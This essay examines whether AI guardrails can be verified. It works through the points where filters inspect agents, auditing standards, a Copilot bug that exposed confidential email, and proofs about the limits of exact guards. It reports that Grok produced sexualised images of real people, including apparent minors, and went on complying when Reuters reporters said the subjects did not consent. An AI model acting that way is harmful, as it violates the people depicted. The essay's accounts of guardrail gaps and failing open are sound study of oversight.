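# Can AI guardrails be verified? Policy documents, refusals and evidence of what happened

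## What is a guardrail, and what would it mean to verify one?

A guardrail is any measure meant to stop an AI system from producing a forbidden output or taking a forbidden action. Most guardrails today are built for language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to reply to what a user types. Many of these models now also act as agents, using other software to search files, send messages, run code or cancel orders. The companies behind them publish usage policies and safety frameworks that describe what the systems will not do, and they build guardrails to keep those promises. A customer, a regulator or a court may later want to know whether a guardrail works in general or whether it worked in a particular case, and these two questions require different evidence.

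Some writers use "guardrail" more loosely. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts policies, technical controls and monitoring as guardrails, and places them in the training data, the model, the application around it and the underlying network. This inventory is useful but too broad for verification, because it puts a written policy and a working filter under one name, even though a written policy stops nothing until somebody builds something that acts on it.

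### One request, followed through

Suppose an employee asks a company's AI assistant to summarise the month's emails about the finance director's pay. The assistant can search mailboxes and send messages, but under the company's rules it must not reveal confidential emails to staff who lack clearance. Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building such systems, lists four points at which a guardrail can inspect an agent's work: the user's input, the model's proposed tool call, the tool's response, and the final output.

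An input filter may check the request first. The filter is often a second, smaller model, such as Llama Guard, trained to sort text into permitted and forbidden categories. It can miss a forbidden request or raise a false alarm by blocking a permitted one. It would probably miss the question about pay, because the question contains nothing violent or abusive and a filter that sees only the text cannot tell who has a right to the answer. False alarms become a burden when real attacks are rare. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) reports that if one request in a hundred is an attack, only 22.7% of the alarms from the best locally run judge model are genuine.

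A filter can also break, and what happens then depends on how its builders designed it. In the experiments of *MAS-Guard* (2026), one filter let content pass whenever its scanner hit an error, which engineers call failing open. The alternative, failing closed, blocks legitimate work whenever the filter goes down. A check can also reject an input after the main model has started work on it, if developers run the two in parallel to save time, an option offered in OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review*.

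The main model comes next, along with the system prompt, which is the set of instructions its operator has placed ahead of the conversation. These might include "Do not disclose confidential emails." Nothing enforces that instruction. The model receives it as text, together with the user's messages and whatever the tools return, and an email in the search results may contain instructions that contradict it. Attackers exploit this with a technique called prompt injection.

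The model also has a tendency to refuse certain requests on its own, which its developer trained into it using examples and ratings of good and bad replies. This training makes some replies more likely and others less likely, so the model can still make mistakes. *AgentTrust* (2026) argues for adding a checker outside the model for this reason. The training is also general, so it may cover bomb recipes but is unlikely to cover who may see this finance director's salary.

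If the model goes ahead, it proposes a tool call, here a search of the mailboxes. Limits on tools apply at this point. Ordinary software can check whether the employee's account has permission to read those emails, or can hold the action until a person approves it. A filter for harmful text is a poor substitute. *AgentTrust* points out that Llama Guard's verdict on a command that erases a whole disk will depend on the surrounding text, although the command is irreversible in any context. Tool limits can also fail, because somebody may have granted the assistant wider access than its users have, or the action may take a route that the check doesn't cover. OpenAI warns developers that agent-level guardrails "don't run everywhere". In a chain of agents, input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the one that produces the final answer. Tool guardrails run only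 on the tools to which a developer has attached them.

Last, an output filter may scan the reply. It runs too late to stop anything a tool has already done, such as sending a message. It may also receive only a summary that omits the original email's confidential label.

Settings at these points can interact in ways a developer might not expect. In an example from Microsoft, a model has a control for violent content on input and output, and an agent that uses the model has its own guardrail, which covers violence on input and output but not in tool traffic. The agent's guardrail replaces the model's entirely, and two of the four points, tool calls and tool responses, are not scanned for violence.

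### Preventing errors and finding them

Accountants have long dealt with similar problems, and two of their terms apply well to guardrails. Auditors distinguish preventive controls from detective controls, and the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) gives an example of each. A firm that pays its suppliers by cheque can bar the employee who initiates a payment from also signing the cheque, a preventive control that makes unauthorised payments harder. It can also compare its own books with the bank's records afterwards, a detective control that can reveal a withdrawal nobody entered.

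The guardrails in the pay example are all preventive controls, which act before or during the event. A weekly search through stored conversations for summaries of confidential mail would be a detective control. After-the-fact verification is broader and means using records or other evidence to check what happened in past interactions. The company can do it, and so can a customer or outside auditor with adequate records.

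Prevention has a clear advantage here because a firm cannot undo the disclosure of a salary the way it might recover a mistaken payment. But from outside, a filter that has stopped running without warning looks much like one that has found nothing to block, so somebody has to check afterwards to tell which happened.

### Design and operation

A control can fail because it is badly designed or because it does not operate as designed, so auditors test for both. The American standard for auditing a company's controls over its financial reporting is *AS 2201*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies. Under this standard, an auditor tests design effectiveness by asking whether a control would meet its objective if competent people operated it as prescribed, and operating effectiveness by asking whether the control does operate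 as designed. An output filter that looks for the word "confidential" is badly designed, because a summary can reveal confidential information without using the word. A well-designed permission check fails in operation if an engineer switches it off and forgets to turn it back on.

*Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US government's rulebook on internal control, published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), treats implementation as a separate step between design and operation. A control is implemented if it exists and the organisation has put it to use. To assess operating effectiveness, managers look at a whole period and determine whether the organisation applied the control at the relevant times, how consistently, and by what means.

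That focus on a period limits what a favourable finding can establish about a single conversation. Under the PCAOB standard, a control can count as effective even if it sometimes deviated from its design, so a filter could receive a clean report for the year and still have failed in the conversation in dispute. Auditors who find no errors in the accounts also may not infer that the controls worked. They must test the controls directly, by methods that range from watching staff to re-performing the control. Similarly, the absence of known scandals does not show that a chatbot's guardrails worked, because users may never have asked a question that tested them.

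### Four claims

For a single interaction, these distinctions separate four claims that people often run together.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | Why the next claim does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| A rule exists | The dated policy document or written instruction | A company can publish a rule and build nothing to enforce it |
| An installed guardrail implements the rule | Program code, settings, and a history of which version was in use | The guardrail may not cover this step, or may have broken down |
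| The guardrail ran on this interaction | An entry tied to this interaction, with the guardrail's version and its result | The guardrail may have reached the wrong result, or the system may have ignored it |
| The outcome obeyed the rule | The full output and all tool actions, plus the facts on which the rule depends | (Last claim) |

Evidence for the last two claims is the hardest to get, and a stored conversation can lack much of it. ISACA, an association of information-systems auditors, describes an assistant that correctly answers a question about executive pay for someone who was not authorised to see the data. The transcript would contain the question and an accurate reply, and would look normal. To find the breach, an investigator needs to know what data the assistant retrieved and whether the person had a right to it. To find out why it happened, the investigator also needs to know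 whether a policy check ran and what the result was.

Proof that a check took place does not show that the decision was right. In *guardscope*, a study of controls on AI agents by Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), counting an action as "checked" does not imply that the decision was correct. The study treats a control's own log as a claim to compare with independent observations of the computer.

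Conversely, an outcome that obeys the rule is only weak evidence that the guardrail worked. If the assistant revealed nothing about the finance director's pay, the permission check may have stopped it, but the model may also have refused on its own, or the search may have found nothing.

A fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's workplace assistant, shows that some of these claims can be true while another is false. According to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*, customers began reporting in January 2026 that Copilot's chat was summarising emails labelled confidential. Microsoft confirmed that this happened even where the customer had configured a data loss prevention policy, a setting meant to keep Copilot from using such material. The rule and the control were both in place, but Copilot still broke the rule, and an administrator who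 checked only the settings would have found nothing wrong.

Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), whose writer's own organisation was among those affected, describes a test of the control using a confidential email about a fictitious "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it could find a reference but could not disclose the content. Microsoft's fix had already arrived by then, so the test is good evidence that the control worked that day but no evidence of whether it worked in January.

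### Why language models make this harder

The Copilot rule was easier to check than some, since an email either carries a label or does not. For conventional software, the PCAOB standard lets an auditor who has tested a fully automated control once rely on it in later years without repeating the test, provided that the company's safeguards over program changes remain effective and the auditor verifies that the control has not changed. The reasoning is that a program that calculated interest correctly last year will do so again if it has the same code and a correct table of rates. This reasoning is harder to apply to a language model.

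One obstacle is that a model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 876 harmful prompts, using 20 combinations of random seed (the number that starts off the random choices) and temperature (the setting for how much randomness to allow). On average, the model refused 83.1% of the time and fully complied 5.9% of the time, but for 32% of the prompts its decision changed at least once across the 20 runs. The 32% figure comes from one small and by now old model, and should not be applied to current ones. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes the more general point that a single response is a poor guide to how a model behaves, even when the prompt and settings stay the same. Re-running a disputed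 request therefore shows what the model can do, but may reveal little about what it did in the original exchange.

Many rules for AI systems also concern meaning, so even the fourth claim is open to argument. Vassilev gives the example of the request "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could come from a historian, a cryptography student or a thief. Two careful reviewers with the complete record might disagree about whether an answer broke the rule. Automated reviewers also disagree. In *The Instability of Safety*, the share of prompts with a changed decision fell from 32% to 27.3% when a different AI model graded the replies. This vagueness is one reason it is hard to prove mathematically that a system follows such rules. A limit on which mailboxes an account may open is far easier to check, so a company can make part of a policy easier to verify by restating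 it as a limit on tools. Other rules, such as "do not help anyone plan a burglary", can't be expressed as permission settings.

Guardrails are also harder to verify because AI systems change. COSO, the American committee whose framework many companies use for their internal controls, warns in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) that models, prompts and data sources can change rapidly, sometimes without visible notice, and that a change to safety filters can materially alter the risks. Some of these changes come from a supplier, and the company using the system can't control them. They divide the period an auditor reviews, because under the GAO standards managers who used substantially different controls at different times must evaluate each arrangement separately. If a supplier replaces the model in April and the filter in June, the company may have three arrangements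 to account for in one year, and a test from May is weak evidence about a conversation in July. COSO therefore advises companies, where the stakes are high, to keep enough information for a later investigation, such as logs of prompts, outputs and model versions.

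## What can a policy document show, and what can it not?

A policy document is a written statement of what a company or its systems will do. It can be a short usage policy or notice of a new restriction, or a long safety framework or legally required risk assessment. For most people outside a company, these documents are the only easily available evidence about its guardrails. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a useful case for judging how much they are worth, because journalists, researchers and regulators all examined the system themselves.

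### The images of New Year 2026

Grok has an account on X, the xAI-owned social network formerly called Twitter, and replies publicly when users address it in a post. In late December 2025, users began asking it to alter photographs of real women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or placing them in sexual poses. Demand jumped on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in their New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, that the account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

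The Times estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised images of women. It ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to pick out pictures containing women and the other to classify those pictures as sexual or not. Staff then checked a selection by hand.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a group that researches online hate and disinformation, drew a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced between 29 December and 8 January. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or coated in fluid intended to look sexual. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 images in the sample, or 65%, as sexualised. The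 CCDH scaled this up to an estimate of 3,002,712 among the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced in that period. The person was probably a child in 101 of the sexualised images in the sample, which gave an estimate of 23,338.

Sampling error is less than one percentage point either way for the larger of these figures. The estimate for children rests on only 101 pictures, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and classifier mistakes could add to that. The meaning of the numbers is more uncertain, because the CCDH judged images by appearance. Its three million would include a picture of a willing adult in swimwear, and its figure for children is not a count of images that a court has found illegal. Even so, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), from a separate non-profit group, reported that 53% of more than 20,000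 Grok images showed people in minimal attire. The three counts used different definitions, but all fell between two fifths and two thirds of images, and no plausible correction would make the problem small.

### What X announced and what reporters found

On 8 January X limited image creation by the Grok account to users who pay for premium features. On 14 January the company said it had taken technological measures "to prevent the Grok account from allowing" edits that put real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis, in an announcement quoted by Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The restriction applied to every X user, including those who pay.

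X's wording covered only the Grok account, but a reader of the headline would think that Grok could no longer make such pictures at all. People can also create images privately in Grok's app and on its website, and Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that the restrictions did not apply there. Even on the public account, Grok produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits, though it largely ignored requests for bikinis.

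Several governments responded to the announcement itself. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, called it "a welcome development" but continued the investigation it had opened two days earlier. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok. The European Commission said only that it would assess the changes carefully.

Nine Reuters journalists, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, then tested Grok. Reuters published the results on 3 February in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, and The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives a full account. The reporters submitted photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They invented stories in which the subject was a friend, colleague or stranger who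 had not consented.

Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts from Reuters reporters. In 31 of the 45 cases the reporter had warned that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 that the images would be used to degrade the person. One reporter told Grok that a colleague had suffered abuse as a child and definitely did not consent, and Grok returned two images of him in a bikini. In a second round, on 27 and 28 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts. Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate reflected a change to the model, a change of policy or randomness. With so few prompts, a fall from 82% to 67% would happen about one time in ten even if nothing had changed.

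Grok's public account had by then stopped producing the images in large numbers, but the chatbot still complied when the reporters asked it directly. They also gave the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Alphabet's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time, typically with a warning about consent. Since three competitors could block these requests, the difficulty of the task does not explain Grok's results.

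The reporters wrote their 98 prompts to probe the system, so 82% is not Grok's failure rate in ordinary use. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the results cover neither. Because the subjects were colleagues taking part in the test, it measured how Grok treats a request when the user says consent is missing.

The results do not clearly contradict X's announcement, whose wording referred to the Grok account. X had also promised further restrictions in places "where such content is illegal", but it did not name those places, so a tester in London could not know whether London was one of them. The two companies did not answer Reuters' detailed questions, and xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies."

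### X's own risk reports

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess the risks their services create. X has produced three annual reports on these risks, but none of them mentioned Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

In the third report, from August 2025, X (2025) rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". X's staff first score the inherent risk, meaning the danger without any controls, by combining the probability of the harm with its severity. They then multiply that by a score for the strength of the controls to get the residual risk. X judged the probability to be between likely and almost certain and the severity to be high, so the inherent risk was high. It rated its controls as "managed", meaning well defined and regularly reviewed, and the residual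 risk came out low, which put the problem in the lowest of three priority tiers.

Readers can follow this method but can't check the result, because the published version omits how many accounts X suspended and how many posts it removed. To estimate how far the material spread, X used the share of user reports that concerned child exploitation, which it concedes is an imperfect measure. Several of the listed controls rely on hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with those of known abuse images. This works well against old material in circulation, but it can't match an image that Grok has just made, because that image is not on any list. X also describes other detection tools, with some details removed. It acknowledges that generative AI might increase the risk, and adds that no particular incident during the year changed the overall picture.

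Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it in these reports. She also argues that the low rating bears little relation to what happened on the platform. This second criticism is weaker, because X states that the assessment reflects its services "at and around 30 June 2025", six months before the flood of images. The rating might have been defensible in June and badly wrong by January.

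European law addresses that gap by also requiring a platform to assess a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical impact on its risks. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an investigation on 26 January that covers whether X carried out such an assessment for Grok's functions and sent it to the Commission. If X did not, the missing report may matter more than the three that exist. During the January outcry, the Commission also ordered X to preserve data (Creatives Unite, *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore*), which should make the facts easier to reconstruct. The Commission had published no findings on Grok by early December 2026.

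### Ofcom's investigation

Ofcom has powers that the reporters lacked. It contacted X on 5 January, opened a formal investigation under Britain's Online Safety Act on 12 January, and sent legally binding requests for information a week later. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that companies must answer such requests accurately, completely and on time or face a fine. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* also lists a study planned for February and March, in which Ofcom researchers would use the regulator's own accounts and devices to test X and Grok within X.

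This work found a fault unrelated to the reports that had prompted it. In an October update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom said that in certain circumstances, accounts that X had not verified as belonging to adults could still access pornography behind its age gate. A parent who read X's rules and then tried the age gate once might easily have concluded that it worked. X closed the gap when Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom decided to concentrate on X's duties on illegal content. It made no findings on X's duties to protect children from harmful material, and it had not yet reached even a provisional decision on the illegal content.

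Ofcom also has to decide how far to trust figures that X supplies. In May 2026 X committed to review user reports of suspected terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. Its first quarterly figures met these targets. In October Ofcom said it would cross-check the figures against its own tests and still had concerns about how effectively X took down illegal material. The figures do not cover Grok's images, but the problem is general. A measure of speed counts a quick review as a success even if the moderator wrongly leaves the post up.

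Companies have resisted requests of this kind. On 30 October 2026 the High Court in London rejected a challenge by X, Meta and TikTok to separate Ofcom demands for data about content moderation. The Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026) explains that the companies wanted the Act's system of transparency reports to limit what else Ofcom could request, and that the court disagreed. Ofcom can therefore request data beyond what companies publish in those reports.

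### Why a document cannot settle what happened

Much of what companies write in policy documents states their intentions. When X announced its January restrictions, it said that it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. A day later, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, and images from posts that X had removed could still be opened through a direct link. X may have meant what it said, because zero tolerance is an attitude, and a company can sincerely hold it while its systems fail to find such images.

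Statements about what a company does are easier to test, at least in principle. For example, X wrote in its risk report that all products go through safety checks before deployment, which would be false if Grok's image editing had skipped them. But X gives no date, method or result for the check on any particular product, so readers have nothing to check the claim against.

Whoever writes a document also chooses what it covers. Leaving things out is not necessarily dishonest, since no document can cover everything, but someone with a complaint has to work out whether the document covers the service involved. This is hard when several services share a name. Users can alter a photograph with "Grok" in a public reply on X, in the Grok app or on the Grok website. Laws also have limited scope. Ofcom cannot investigate whether the standalone Grok service created illegal images, because the Online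 Safety Act generally doesn't cover images that a chatbot makes without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with one another on the service.

Documents also go out of date, and it can be hard to tell which version applied on a given day. Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that the new restrictions did not extend to Grok's app or website. But Ofcom wrote in its October update that the company, by then renamed SpaceXAI, had introduced restrictions on the standalone service around the time the investigation opened, to stop people generating images of real people in revealing clothes. Both accounts could be right if the company added the restrictions late in January, or only for British users. Without a dated history of the company's settings, nobody outside it can tell which rules the app applied to a photograph uploaded on 20 January.

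Even a current and complete policy contains no record of individual events. Suppose a woman discovers that somebody used Grok to undress her in a photograph on 5 January, and she wants to know whether any guardrail examined the request. She can learn from X's rules that the image was forbidden, and from the risk report that X thought its controls were well managed the previous June. Neither document shows whether a filter failed or there was no filter, so she needs a record of the exchange itself. Some laws require companies to keep such records, and the Grok case has prompted a proposal for logs of refusals that outsiders could inspect.

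The CCDH's estimate would not answer her question either. It is much better evidence of what Grok produced overall than X's documents are, but it is based on finished images, so it gives no information about what happened inside the system.

### What documents are good for

A written policy gives investigators a standard to judge conduct against. X states in its risk report that its rules apply to AI-generated material as they do to anything else, so it would struggle to argue that Grok's pictures fell outside them. Precise statements are the most useful. Ofcom can check whether X met a target of reviewing 85% of reports within 48 hours, but it would have a harder time showing that X had failed to be "committed to making X a safe platform".

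Documents can also show who is responsible. According to X's report, an independent compliance function reviews the risk assessment's results and its method, including whether the method is adequate and complete. X's management approved the assessment strategy, and the board of X's European company took part in the work. If the Commission decides that leaving out Grok was a breach, it will know whom to question.

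A company's reports can also become evidence against it. On 3 December 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* reports that the Commission pointed to the company's first four annual risk assessments, over which the risk had remained largely unchanged. Meta can still contest the findings. X seems to have foreseen this use of its own reports. It writes that the results "should not be used for other regulatory or litigation purposes", but this request does not by itself stop a regulator from reading them.

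Publishing a false claim can also have legal consequences. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies for deceptive practices. Wayne Unger, a law professor at Quinnipiac University, told Reuters that xAI could face such action, though he thought the states were more likely to move first. The Independent reports that by early February, 35 state attorneys general had written to xAI to ask how it planned to stop Grok producing non-consensual images, and California's had sent a letter ordering it to stop generating explicit ones. To bring a deception case, investigators need a statement they can compare with the facts, and a published policy provides one. Companies therefore have a reason to word their policies narrowly, for example by making promises only about "the Grok account" rather than Grok in general, because this leaves less to sue over.

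But proving a claim false requires evidence from elsewhere, such as the Reuters test or the data Ofcom demanded.

### What a management certificate covers

Some companies support their policies with a certificate or report from an outside auditor. X's risk report cites an external audit of its privacy and security programme for the two years to 25 May 2025, which found the programme in line with ISO 27001 and ISO 27701, the international standards for managing information security and privacy. The audit is relevant to whether X looks after its users' data, but it has little bearing on how Grok responds when somebody uploads a photograph of a person and asks for an edited version showing them in a bikini.

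ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a comparable standard for AI. As a management-system standard, it sets requirements for how an organisation runs its work on AI, but leaves the organisation to decide how well each AI system must perform. To meet the standard, the organisation must define which activities the management system covers, adopt an AI policy and give people clear responsibilities. It must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls, and justify leaving out any control on the standard's list. It must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what goes wrong.

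Certification auditors usually work in two stages. They first read the documents, then interview staff and sample records to see whether the company follows its own procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter checks in between.

A certificate is therefore better evidence than a policy alone, because an independent auditor has looked for signs that the company follows the policy. If the company says it investigates every serious incident, the auditor can pick one and ask to see the file. Such checks provide evidence of whether management procedures exist and are used. They may also reveal whether the company has forgotten about a product, if that product is within the certificate's scope.

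The company again chooses the scope, so a customer should check that the certificate covers the relevant product rather than, for example, an internal tool or another subsidiary. The standard also does not limit how many forbidden requests a guardrail may miss, and auditors can award a certificate without sending the chatbot a single forbidden prompt. A company might know that its filter misses one such request in five, record this as a risk, accept it under its own criteria, and remain certified. The certificate does not include test results, so a customer who wants to know the miss rate has to ask for them.

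## Can a guardrail be proved to work before it is used?

A mathematical proof would be stronger evidence than a certificate, because it would cover every case in advance, including the ones no auditor thought to sample. Engineers have proofs like this for some software, including the core of one small operating system. In 2025 and 2026, several researchers published theorems about whether AI guardrails can be proved to work in the same way. None of the theorems proves that every guardrail can be broken, although headlines said one did, and they leave room for some useful guarantees.

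### The perfect guard

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) treats a policy as a set of forbidden outputs, so any text is either forbidden or permitted. A guard is a program that reads a prompt and the model's output, and either blocks or passes the output. The paper calls a guard sound if it blocks every forbidden output and permissive if it passes every permitted one. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a guard that blocks everything is sound and one that passes everything is permissive. An exact guard has both properties, which is what most people would mean by a perfect guardrail.

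Their main theorem is that if a model can produce any finite piece of text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if there is an algorithm that can take any text and correctly answer whether the policy forbids it. The algorithm can take any finite amount of time, but it can't answer "unsure".

The first half of the proof is simple, because a decision algorithm for the policy can serve as the guard. For the other half, suppose an engineer has an exact guard and wants to know whether some text is forbidden. The guard needs a prompt as well as an output, so she runs the model on one prompt after another, with every possible sequence of random choices, until it produces the text. This search might be impractically long, but it must end because the model can produce any text. She then gives the guard the prompt and the text, and its verdict shows whether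 the text is forbidden. This procedure is a decision algorithm for the policy, so a policy that has no decision algorithm can't have an exact guard.

The proof does not depend on how the guard works, so a guard that is itself a large language model faces the same limit. Randomness doesn't help, because for an undecidable policy every randomised guard has some output on which it is wrong at least half the time. A guard for such a policy also makes infinitely many errors. If it made only finitely many, an engineer could list them in a table of exceptions and the corrected guard would be exact, which the proof rules out.

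### A list of phrases and a rule about programs

A policy that forbids any output containing a phrase from a fixed list, such as the names of nerve agents, is decidable, because a program can read the text once, compare it with the list, and always give the right answer. An exact guard for this policy is easy to write. The policy can also allow for a little context, for example by banning one word unless a second word directly follows it. But the guarantee covers only the list. The policy permits a recipe that refers to the nerve agent by a nickname, so the guard makes no error when it passes the recipe. If the aim was to stop recipes, the control is badly designed even though it operates perfectly.

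Suppose the policy forbids any program that would delete a customer database. A guard could search the program for the delete command, but a program may contain the command and never reach it, or assemble it from pieces while running. No other method is right about every program either. For any program P, somebody could write a second program that runs P and then deletes the database. The second program breaks the rule exactly when P finishes, so a guard that was always right could be used to find out whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. If one existed, somebody could write a program that applied the algorithm to its own code and then did the opposite of what the algorithm predicted.

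The same difficulty affects every policy that forbids some programs, permits others, and judges them only by the actions they take. It can arise even in short, readable code. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and "opens the safe", the paper's stand-in for any forbidden action, if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, but they have no proof.

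Many real policies concern what readers will do with a text, and proofs that outputs cannot be verified apply to these policies less than some researchers suggest. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, compare a chatbot that leads a person into crime to an agent that passes a dangerous program to another computer, and conclude that nobody can verify such outputs. Amer and colleagues prove a similar result for an imaginary recipient who carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They warn that it "is not a theorem about persuasion". Their reading is better than Franco and Gershenson's because no human reader resembles that recipient.

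### Catching violations and clearing programs

Breaking a rule of the form "never do X" is easier to prove than obeying it. If a program opens the safe at step 5,000, the number 5,000 is a certificate of the violation, and anyone can check it by running the program for that many steps. Every program that breaks the rule has a certificate like this. But a program that has run for a million steps without opening the safe may still open it at the next step. Pérez-Acle proves that no system of finite, machine-checkable certificates can cover every program that obeys the rule without also covering one that breaks it.

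Some safe programs can be proved safe, so the paper's abstract is too strong when it states that "no safe program can be cleared for good". A program with no instruction to open the safe, for example, is easy to clear by reading it. When Pérez-Acle examined all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small programming language, methods that give a verdict only on conclusive evidence settled the safety of 98.2% of them. But no correct method can clear every safe program. For any correct set of rules, someone can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety under those rules and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rules certified this program, it would open the safe and the rules would be wrong. So correct rules never certify it, and it searches for ever without doing any harm.

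Some other rules are harder to check because a program can follow or break them without leaving conclusive evidence. Suppose a rule says that a program must eventually answer every request. Answering one request doesn't prove that it will answer the next, and a program that hasn't answered yet may just be slow.

These results concern everything a program might ever do. A finished interaction has a finite record, and if that record is complete, it can show whether the safe was opened. This is a large advantage of after-the-fact verification.

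A time limit also removes the impossibility. If a program can run for at most an hour, a gatekeeper can find out whether it misbehaves by running it for an hour in a sandbox, a sealed environment where it can do no damage. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker, even one that reads the code, can always be right and always be much faster than running the program. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answers well before the hour is up, the program still has time to do this, so the answer is wrong.

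Programs like these are deliberately awkward, so Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs to measure how often ordinary ones cause trouble. There were 200,000 at each of eleven lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions, and each test ran a program for a limited number of steps. Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. Among those with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs, a 16-step test 2.9% and a 32-step test 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs at any length.

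A separate experiment tested each of eight gatekeepers on a program written to defeat it. The one that ran the program for the whole time limit was right every time, while the seven faster ones were wrong every time. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical". The evidence supports this for random strings of instructions, but the error counts left out programs whose true behaviour the experiment could not establish, which may include difficult cases. Moreover, the code an AI system writes is not random, especially when an attacker has influenced it.

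### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In June 2026 a NIST press release, *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, publicised a different theorem, which Vassilev had proved in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy*. The release quoted him as saying that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust" against adversarial prompts. The trade press repeated the claim, for example in Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*.

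Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev builds on a version of this result that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, which concerns the complexity of strings of characters. A string's complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million repetitions of "a" have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million random letters have high complexity because the program more or less has to contain them all.

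The proof starts from the set of prompts that a policy blocks, which is infinite. Only finitely many programs are below a given length, say a million bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt, so infinitely many blocked prompts have a complexity above a million bits. Suppose someone could prove this about a particular prompt. Then a program could work through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one showing that a particular blocked prompt has a complexity above a million bits, and print that prompt. This program would be short, because the number one million takes only 20 bits to write and the rest might take a few thousand. It would therefore print something that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so no such proof exists.

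This part of the argument correctly applies Chaitin's theorem to prompts. But the statement it shows to be unprovable is about a prompt's complexity. Vassilev concludes from this that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy", which does not follow. The prompts in the proof all come from the set that the policy blocks, and a filter can block a prompt without determining its complexity.

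Suppose a filter blocks every prompt that contains the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, some are enormously complex, and beyond a certain level nobody can prove how complex they are. The theorem therefore applies in full, yet the filter catches every one of them by looking for a single word. The theorem also applies to a filter that blocks all prompts and so lets nothing through.

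The paper seems to go wrong by switching statements. The main text gives "x is an adversarial prompt that Π deems unacceptable", where Π is the policy, as an example of a truth to be checked. The proof in the appendix is about a different statement, "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n". Vassilev also offers a version for real systems, which limit the length of prompts. When the statement about complexity is false, the proof of that version counts the theorem as satisfied because nobody can prove the statement, but a checker that does not prove a false statement is working properly.

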